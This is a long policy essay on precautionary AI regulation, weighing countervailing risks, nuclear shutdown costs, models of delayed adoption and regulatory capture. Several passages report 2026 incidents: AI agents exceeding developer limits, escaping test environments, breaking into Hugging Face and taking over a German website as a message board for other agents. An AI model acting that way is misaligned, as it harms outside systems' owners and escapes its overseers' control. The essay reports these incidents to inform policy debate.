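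Loss of control over AI seems to pass such a test of credibility. People have argued in detail about how it might happen, and in the incidents of 2026 agents went beyond the limits their developers had set, though these were far from a permanent loss of control. That is enough for Price, who asks for serious attention to long-term risks alongside present ones, but not for a ban. How much a government should spend or forbid depends on the probability of the disaster as well as its size. At Posner's minimum figure, removing a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction would be worth $60 million, which could pay for a good research programme but would not nearly justify a worldwide halt.

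## What precaution costs and which new risks it creates

A worldwide halt to advanced AI would deprive people of its benefits, but it might also create new dangers, which should worry even someone who cares only about safety. John Graham, who directed Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, and Jonathan Wiener edited *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies on this problem. They distinguish the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from the countervailing risks that the measure creates. In their view, the regulator has to compare the two and may well find that the precaution is still worthwhile.

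### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type | New harm | Who suffers it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same kind | Same people | A government bans models that find software flaws, because hackers might use them. Local companies then leave flaws unrepaired, and hackers break in by other means. |
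| Transfer | Same kind | Other people | A firm moves its tests of AI agents to a country with few rules, and the agents break into computers there. |
| Substitution | Different kind | Same people | A hospital gives up a diagnostic tool that might leak records, and its doctors miss more tumours. |
| Transformation | Different kind | Other people | A moratorium protects a rich country from a dangerous model but delays a malaria drug for people in poorer ones. |

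The same event can belong to different types, depending on the harm people fear. A moratorium might move a model's development to a rival state. This transfers the risk if people fear that the model will help criminals in one country. If they fear a loss of control that would affect everyone, the move offsets the benefit of the moratorium, because the people it was supposed to protect still face the same disaster.

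Graham and Wiener also recommend looking for measures that reduce both risks at once. In the first example, the government could let software companies use the flaw-finding model for a few months before anyone else gets it. Companies could then repair many flaws before hackers got access to the model.

The law professors Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected in 2002 that this kind of analysis is biased against regulation, because people who use it look for a measure's harmful side effects and overlook its helpful ones. For instance, a rule requiring AI companies to guard their models against theft would probably also make customers' data safer. The objection is a good reason to count both kinds of side effect, which is easy to do with Graham and Wiener's method.

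### Whether AI development would move to a rival

Critics of an AI moratorium most often warn that a rival state or a less careful firm would take over the work. Adam Thierer calls bans and pauses futile because many nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were advancing. He makes this argument in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He wants the United States to keep pace with its adversaries while negotiating with them about threatening uses of AI.

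Thierer adds that enforcing a global ban could be dangerous in itself, since it might require mass surveillance or create hostility between nations. His most dramatic example is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion, in a 2023 article, that governments should be willing to bomb data centres to stop the development of powerful AI systems.

Even if a rival would carry on, a moratorium does not necessarily make things worse. If a foreign firm was going to build a dangerous model anyway, a domestic moratorium does not add to that danger, and it removes the danger from domestic models. It makes a catastrophe more likely only if it leads foreign developers to do risky work they would not otherwise have done, or to take less care with work they would have done anyway.

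Suppose a domestic project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless foreign firm running the same project would have a 3% chance. If a moratorium makes the foreign firm certain to take over the project, the risk rises from 2% to 3%. But if the chance of a takeover is only 50%, the risk falls to 1.5%. The moratorium increases the risk only if the chance of a takeover is above two-thirds. This calculation leaves out the separate danger that a hostile state with better AI might use it to threaten its neighbours.

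People disagree about how much AI work would move abroad. Researchers can emigrate, companies can copy software abroad in minutes, and a long moratorium would give other countries time to build data centres. But advanced chips and experienced engineers are scarce, so foreign firms may be unable to expand quickly. A rule that applies to every model sold in a large market also gives companies little reason to leave, since they would have to obey it wherever they were based. A rival government that was racing because it feared falling behind might slow down, or it might see an opportunity to take the lead.

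No country has yet imposed a moratorium on training advanced models, so these forecasts can't be checked against a past case. Thierer's argument is strongest against a long halt by one country alone. It is much weaker against a duty to publish test results, because few companies would move abroad to avoid modest paperwork.

### Two nuclear shutdowns

Nuclear power provides some of the best measurements of what happens when governments stop a technology as a precaution. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. All of the country's reactors had stopped within 14 months, and power companies burned more imported fuel instead. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimated how many people died because electricity became more expensive.

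The study compares regions whose electricity prices rose by different amounts. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in Tokyo, which had obtained 28% of its electricity from nuclear power, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Power companies needed the government's permission to raise prices and had to justify any increase by their costs, so the increases were unlikely to reflect changes in household demand.

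Neidell and colleagues then compared monthly records from 21 cities between 2007 and 2014. Households used less electricity one or two months after a price rise, especially in winter, when most of them needed it for heating. Very cold weather also became deadlier as prices rose. They estimate that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, and the estimate for the whole country is more than 4,500 deaths.

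Neidell and colleagues compare this with a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill 130 people. A summary of an earlier version, published by the Cato Institute, adds an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and concludes that ending nuclear production did more harm than good. The evacuation was also a precaution, so most of the deaths in that total came from an attempt to protect people.

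However, the shutdown could not have saved anyone from an accident that had already happened, so the deaths the shutdown caused should be compared with those it prevented by making another accident less likely. If another accident would have killed about 1,360 people, including evacuees, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to save as many people as it killed. That seems very unlikely, so the conclusion is probably right, but the comparison with Fukushima's death toll does not establish it.

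Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 in response to Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, estimated that this cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. More than half of the cost came from increased risk of death from air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

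Jarvis and colleagues estimated the effect of closing those German reactors by comparing the actual policy with a simulation in which the reactors stayed open. For the simulation, they trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and transmission limits. Olivier Deschenes, one of the three researchers, explains in *Out of phase* (2022) that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

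An earlier working paper gave a higher cost of $12.2 billion a year, along with 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published range is safer to use. Even its lower end is a large cost, yet 81% of Germans supported the policy in 2015. Deschenes suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, whereas a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular coal plant.

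### What carries over to AI

The harm from stopping a technology depends heavily on what people use instead. Germany's nuclear phase-out would have done much less damage if clean sources had replaced the reactors. A government that wants to restrict a medical AI system should therefore find out whether patients would see a careful specialist instead or face a long wait for care. As in Germany, people harmed by the restriction may never know it harmed them.

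But the shutdowns took away electricity that people already depended on. A moratorium on training more capable models would leave existing models in use, so people would lose only possible improvements. A closer parallel would be an order to withdraw AI systems that hospitals and power companies already rely on. Researchers also know fairly well how many people coal smoke kills, but they can only guess how many lives an unbuilt model would have saved.

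The possible damage also differs. A serious nuclear accident can kill thousands of people and make land uninhabitable, but it would not end civilisation. Jarvis and colleagues could compare the cost of the phase-out with plausible estimates of the cost of an accident. No such comparison is available for human extinction, so the German result cannot show that precautions against it are too expensive.

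Both shutdowns followed a concrete warning, which critics of precautionary AI policy should also take into account. Japan had just suffered a meltdown, and Germany was reacting to the same accident. Waiting for a documented disaster therefore does not guarantee a sensible response, and fear may make it worse. In *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017), Jonathan Wiener notes that hasty reactions to a vivid crisis can lead to unwise rules. A government that considers its options before a disaster may have more time to look for countervailing risks.

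### How often the alarm is false

Japan and Germany are only two cases, and researchers may have studied them because the results looked bad. The European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* includes a broader review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and found only four in which a government had regulated as a precaution and later evidence showed the regulation was unnecessary. In the others, the danger was real, scientists still disagreed about it, or the government had never regulated.

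One of the four was the American swine flu programme of 1976. After a soldier died of the virus, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The other three were restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on food irradiation, and the response to a maize disease.

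The review is a good answer to anyone who cites a long list of supposed false alarms as an argument against precaution. But its sample consists of disputed cases, not precautions in general, so it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken. The sample also cannot include products that nobody invented because a rule discouraged them.

A precaution can also be a mistake when the danger is real. Nuclear accidents do happen, but Germany's nuclear phase-out did harm because the coal burned instead was more dangerous. Hansen and Tickner put such trade-offs between risks in a separate category, which is reasonable for counting false alarms. But anyone judging whether precaution usually does more good than harm would have to count those cases too.

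*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Jonathan Wiener edited with three colleagues, compares American and European regulation between 1970 and 2004 of 100 risks chosen at random from a list of nearly 3,000. Overall, the two were about equally precautionary, with a slight shift towards greater European strictness in the later years. Critics sometimes treat Europe as a warning of what a precautionary culture does to technology, but these results give reason to doubt so simple a contrast with the United States.

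The differences were in particular risks, with Europe stricter about genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, and the United States stricter about smoking, fine particles in the air and the spread of mad cow disease through donated blood. The comparison ended long before the EU's AI Act, and it measured how strict the rules were, not whether they were worth their cost. Still, it makes "European precaution" a poor explanation for how Europe's technology industry as a whole has fared.

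### Estimates for AI rules and delays

The estimated cost of AI rules varies greatly from rule to rule. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected the supplier of an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's price, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one.

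In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws, which it said would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers rules on data and cybersecurity as well as AI, and the Commission had an interest in a large number because it was promoting the package. The estimate concerns paperwork and testing for lawful products, so it doesn't show what it would cost to stop developing advanced models.

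Delaying AI and other automation by a year could leave US output roughly $180 billion to $1.1 trillion lower the following year. This estimate assumes an economy of about $30 trillion and uses a 2023 forecast by McKinsey, a consulting firm, that these technologies could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual US growth up to 2040. The loss would continue each year until the economy caught up. A moratorium only on training AI models would cost less, because companies could still find new uses for existing models.

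The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a much larger estimate in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which measures the harm from delay in years of life. He considers only the interests of people alive today and supposes that superintelligent AI might eliminate ageing. In his simplest calculation, someone who could otherwise expect to live another 40 years might live about 1,400. Trying to build superintelligence would raise that person's life expectancy even if the attempt had a 97% chance of killing everyone.

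This result depends on the enormous assumed benefit, just as the opposite result in the ruin argument depends on an infinite loss. Someone who doubts that AI would end ageing, or who also cares about future generations, has no reason to accept anything like a 97% risk. In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, which account for safety research and the diminishing value of extra years, it is best to reach advanced capabilities quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. So even an argument that delay is extremely harmful can leave room for a well-timed precaution.

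### Waiting in order to learn

During a delay, people may also learn whether the technology is dangerous, a benefit that none of these estimates include. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this benefit mathematically. In the model, society has an old technology and a new one that grows faster. The new one may cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

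A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. In the version that Acemoglu and Lensman use for their worked example, this means

*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)].

*Q*<sub>N</sub> and *Q*<sub>O</sub> are the sector's potential output with the new and the old technology, and the *g* terms are their growth rates. *μ* is the current belief that the new technology is dangerous, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is. *η* is the chance of being unable to switch back, *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and *ρ* is the discount rate. The expression in square brackets is the total loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the damage in excess of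 the new technology's output.

The worked example starts with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming. If it is, it would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The figures below come from applying the formula to these values, assuming that no disaster occurs.

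| Years without a disaster | Belief that one will come | Sectors that should have adopted, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

A faster-growing technology should start spreading earlier but take longer to reach every sector. It should take longer because its potential damage also grows faster, and because its long-term benefits are so large that a short delay matters less.

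These figures are not a timetable for AI, because they depend heavily on the assumed probability of disaster. If the initial belief in a disaster were 2% instead of 20%, the slower-growing technology should reach every sector after about 14 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman arrived at 20% by taking the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubling it to include lesser disasters. They acknowledge that the parameter values are hugely uncertain.

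The result depends on irreversibility. If every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. The result also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in general use. But if people learn about the danger mostly by using the technology, slow adoption also slows the learning that was supposed to justify the delay.

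In the model, the new technology also improves at the same rate however few sectors adopt it, so the result supports using AI gradually, not halting its development. Because the model contains only one economy, it cannot show what a country should do if a rival adopts AI faster. A cautious country might learn from the rival's mistakes, or it might suffer the same disaster without having enjoyed the benefits.

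Acemoglu and Lensman also argue that companies left to themselves tend to adopt the technology too fast, because other people bear part of the damage. Companies may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting other sectors use it. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation, although a government would have to know which sectors were the most dangerous.

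### Learning by trial and error

Thierer thinks we should learn about AI mainly by using it. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies and business models unless there is a good reason to stop them. Companies discover faults when customers use their products and correct them in the next version. A rule that requires proof of safety before release prevents this learning, and it may still miss important faults that nobody foresaw.

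Thierer is not arguing for lawlessness. He wants courts to award damages to people whom AI harms, and regulators to recall dangerous products. He prefers remedies after the event partly because governments rarely correct rules made in advance. He cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. (Rules with a built-in review would reduce this problem.)

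His case is persuasive for much of AI. If a shop's chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours, it will annoy some of them, but the shop can correct the error the same afternoon. Months of official tests beforehand would cost more than the mistake and might not find it.

People learn much less from market experiments when the first failure is irreversible. The writer Virginia Postrel, whom Thierer quotes, describes mistakes as "correctable by-products of experimentation", but no one could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. Nor could a court award damages afterwards, and even a much smaller catastrophe could cost more than the company responsible could pay. In either case, the prospect of a lawsuit would do too little to make the company careful.

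Thierer accepts part of this. He would generally reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify, and perhaps some police uses of algorithmic profiling. The "or" suggests that one item on the list is enough, in which case a permanent loss of control over AI would qualify, since it would be irreversible and catastrophic. But Thierer also wants critics to prove the risk with an analysis of costs and benefits, which may be impossible for a danger without precedent. He does not explain what a government should do when a harm would clearly be irreversible but nobody can show that it is probable.

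Trial and error can still be useful for dangerous systems if the trials are small enough. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that their argument might favour experiments in a few sectors, which would reveal problems before the technology spread. For instance, a hospital could try a diagnostic model on one ward, with doctors checking every result. This works less well for an AI agent that can break out of its test environment, as some did in 2026, because the people running the trial may be unable to contain a failure.

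## Who gains from rules written before the evidence

The people who help write a precautionary rule may profit from it even if the danger never appears. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules come to serve the regulated firms or another interest group instead of the public. Critics think AI policy is especially open to capture when nobody can name the danger. Their objection is to who decides what a precaution requires, and one can accept it and still favour precaution in some cases, as Sunstein and Jonathan Wiener both do.

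### From an unnamed danger to a captured rule

The argument has five steps.

1. If nobody has specified the danger, a regulator has no standard against which to measure a rule. An inspector can count asbestos fibres in the air of a factory, but nobody can count how much catastrophic risk a safety plan has removed.
2. The regulator therefore needs help with definitions and tests, and many of the people who understand advanced models best work for the firms that build them.
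3. Those firms have a reason to propose tests that they already pass.
4. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a firm of any size, so it weighs more on small rivals.
5. A vague mandate leaves officials to decide later what counts as reasonable care, and organised groups can lobby them over every decision.

The rules then protect large firms, and it is hard to show that the rules have failed because nobody said what they were meant to prevent.

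*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the rules. Compliance costs can also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A programme that costs $5 million a year takes 0.025% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 10% at one with $50 million.

Professions threatened by AI could benefit from precautionary rules, as could the firms that build it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It treats threatened professions, such as law, medicine and teaching, as the greater concern. For example, an association of lawyers could ask a regulator to ban legal advice from chatbots as a precaution, and its members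 would keep their clients whether or not the advice was dangerous.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's alliance

The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors, raise prices or hold back substitutes. Small groups usually win contests over regulation because each member has so much at stake. Suppose a rule costs 50 million customers $1 each and brings five firms $10 million each. Each firm gains enough to justify hiring a lobbyist, while a customer would lose too little to make opposing the rule worth the time.

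One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones, while limits were tighter where trucks competed more directly with railways. Heavy trucks damage roads, so interest groups can evidently shape a rule even when the danger is concrete. Waiting for a concrete warning would therefore not remove their influence, though it may be harder to detect when the danger is unspecified.

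Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how such rules win public support. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he pointed out that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased both Baptists, who objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who could sell illegally that day without competition from shops. The Baptists supplied a moral argument that the bootleggers could not make. The R Street Institute notes that such an alliance need not be cynical. The Baptists may be right about drink and may never have spoken to a bootlegger.

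Critics of AI regulation cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. The comparison identifies who might gain from a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad, since the same rule could both prevent a disaster and make an incumbent richer.

### Hormones in beef

The European ban on growth hormones in cattle is a standard example of precaution as trade protection. From 1989 the ban also applied to imports, which shut out most American beef because American farmers commonly used the hormones. Consumer groups were worried about cancer, and the ban also left European producers with fewer competitors. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

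In 1997 a WTO panel ruled that Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef did not rest on a proper risk assessment and was a disguised restriction on trade. The panel noted that Europe still let pig farmers use carbadox, a growth promoter that also raised fears of cancer. This difference looked protectionist to the panel because Europe had a surplus of beef and wanted to limit supply, while it had no surplus of pork and cared more about competing abroad in that market.

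The WTO's Appellate Body agreed in 1998 that the risk assessment was inadequate, but it overturned the finding of disguised protection. It accepted that Europeans were genuinely anxious about hormones, and the ban also applied to European farmers. Europe kept the ban, and the United States retaliated in 1999 with 100% duties on about $117 million a year of European goods.

The protective effect of Europe's hormone ban is well documented, but one WTO body inferred a protective motive and another rejected that inference. Since they disagreed even with years of evidence, a press release is unlikely to show why a company supports an AI bill.

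### What seventeen interviews found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of capture in AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations, mostly in the United States. The study excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer asked which policies industry wanted and showed a table of ways industry might influence policymakers. Two researchers then independently classified the answers.

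Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. The definition excludes good laws that companies persuaded a legislature to pass, and bad laws that a legislature wrote without industry influence.

Most of the experts feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none at all. The use of AI policy to affect competition, which is the fear behind most public accusations of capture, came up in only three interviews. One economist thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. A $5 million compliance bill would add only 0.5% to that cost, which supports his view. A think-tank executive said that AI companies had no interest in such barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason is weaker now, since OpenAI and Anthropic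 were preparing to sell shares to the public by September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

One of the experts, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large firms may want stricter rules that require what they already do. These firms would avoid further spending, and their competitors would have to catch up.

Agenda-setting was the channel of influence mentioned most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, a company might hold a workshop on which AI harms matter, or tell legislators that regulation would let China win. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics in 10. Donations and gifts were described as important at the time in only four.

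Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews are useful evidence of what informed people feared in early 2024, though the sample was small and partly chosen for convenience. They could not provide evidence of captured rules, because no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force.

### What the laboratories asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. A licence controls entry to a market, one of the benefits Stigler thought industries seek. But OpenAI also wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high threshold of capability. Congress never created the licence, so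 the proposals did not produce the outcome that Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires.

The same companies were less enthusiastic about some of the rules legislators were writing. In June 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften parts of its AI Act. Wei and colleagues say many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

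In August 2025, OpenAI urged California not to duplicate federal and European requirements (OpenAI, 2025). A month later, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared this kind of outcome.

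A year later, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models for attacks on outside systems during training and testing. OpenAI had just added stronger safeguards of its own, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said in Fortune (2026) that competitors might be less able to absorb such costs.

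This fits the former staffer's account of firms that want the law to require what they already do, but it fits equally well with a company that had a serious accident and learned from it. Suppose a firm would support 80% of the rules that served only its own interests and 60% of those that also served the public. Its support for a rule would then favour capture by a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Someone who thought capture was 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 57%.

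On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent checks of AI systems. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating organisations that can assess AI risks, but it does not itself oblige developers to hire them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes. AB 1405 requires a register of auditors by January 2029, and auditors must be independent and keep records. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers.

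The industry had no single position for the legislature to adopt. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* announced OpenAI's support for both bills on the day Newsom signed them, after the legislature had passed them, so the announcement can hardly have influenced their wording. OpenAI said it had previously declined to endorse some of the four California bills it was now backing, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that it had lobbied against some of them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because it feared that California's standards would diverge from national and international ones, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

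In the same post, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reports. Critics close to the White House replied that the companies wanted to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI's proposal would apply only to the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the company opposes using it to restrict openly released models. If Congress kept to those limits, the critics would be mostly wrong about smaller competitors. But as Diario TI notes, OpenAI did not identify a federal bill, and the effect on rivals would depend on thresholds that nobody has written.

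Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that OpenAI has also testified for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. That position is easier to interpret, because the bill would directly reduce what the company might have to pay. But OpenAI could be sincere in its stated reason, which is that inconsistent state rules are a burden.

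| What is on record | What people infer | What would support the inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licences in 2023 | They wanted to keep out rivals | Private requests for terms that only large firms could meet |
| OpenAI backed SB 813 and AB 1405 | The laws serve OpenAI | Amendments made at its request that weakened the audits or excluded competitors |
| OpenAI called for mandatory national rules | It wants to burden rivals, or it has become more worried | Its lobbying on a specific bill that would be costly for OpenAI itself |
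| Legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying | The lobbying caused the changes | Drafts, letters and testimony from the people who made them |

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The companies' filings add up to $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), though it also lobbies on much besides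 AI.

Campaign spending is much larger and comes from two opposing networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on US elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

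After the November 2026 elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that counted $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races. Meta planned to put $65 million into two groups of its own for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

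These sums contradict an AI safety campaigner's remark, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The network that favours regulation may have spent more in the congressional races. Its funding from Anthropic also raises a question about regulatory capture, because the company might benefit from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Overall, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more persuasive.

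It is also unclear what candidates will do once they win. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) similarly points out that lobbying spending doesn't show whether a company got what it wanted, or even which side of a bill it was on.

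### Capture by delay

Defenders of early rules reply that waiting for evidence can benefit the industry at least as much as early rules can. A company that profits from the absence of rules only has to keep the question open, and it often controls the evidence that would settle it. In nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, participants identified control of information as an important channel of influence. One example was that OpenAI published less about GPT-4, released in 2023, than it had about earlier models.

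A more serious case came to light in September 2026. OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring and used it as a message board for other agents. Company officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. The case shows that a firm can hold back a concrete warning, but OpenAI may have had reasons other than avoiding regulation, such as finishing an investigation or protecting its reputation.

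Delay is also easier to get than a favourable law. A US federal bill must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and most bills effectively need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. An industry can stop a rule by winning at any one of these stages, but must win at all of them to get a rule against its rivals. This makes capture by delay the more likely kind in Washington, though a few firms might find it easier to shape a new rule than to prevent one when an agency already has broad powers.

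The reply strengthens the case for process rules such as incident reporting, but does little to justify a licence whose conditions the same companies would help write.

### Safeguards

A revenue threshold is the most direct way to address the burden on small rivals. Illinois's SB 315 covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure for its main duties. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies qualify under the California law. For a developer at the threshold, a $5 million compliance programme would cost 1% of revenue.

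The threshold has two weaknesses. First, a small company could build a dangerous model, an objection Newsom raised to size limits in 2024. Second, Stigler's theory suggests that five to eight firms with similar interests can organise very easily, and exempt small firms have little reason to object when the large ones propose tests that suit themselves. A legislature could reduce the second problem by also asking exempt firms and outside researchers to comment on the tests.

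Independent auditors can help if the developer does not choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories polluted less.

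AB 1405 sets useful standards of independence for auditors, but the Gujarat result suggests that the source of an auditor's fee matters too. AI auditors' work would also be harder to recheck than pollution auditors' work, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk that a model escapes control. Registered auditors are also an interest group themselves. They would gain from more compulsory audits and from entry requirements that kept other auditors out.

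Publicly funded testing gives regulators expertise that doesn't depend on the firms. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical knowledge inside government and finding independent research funding. Taxpayers need not pay for this, since a government could charge large developers a fee and choose the testers itself. Public testers would still need access to unreleased models, and they might hope for a job at one of the companies they test. Several of their interviewees expected more people to move between government and industry once rules were in force.

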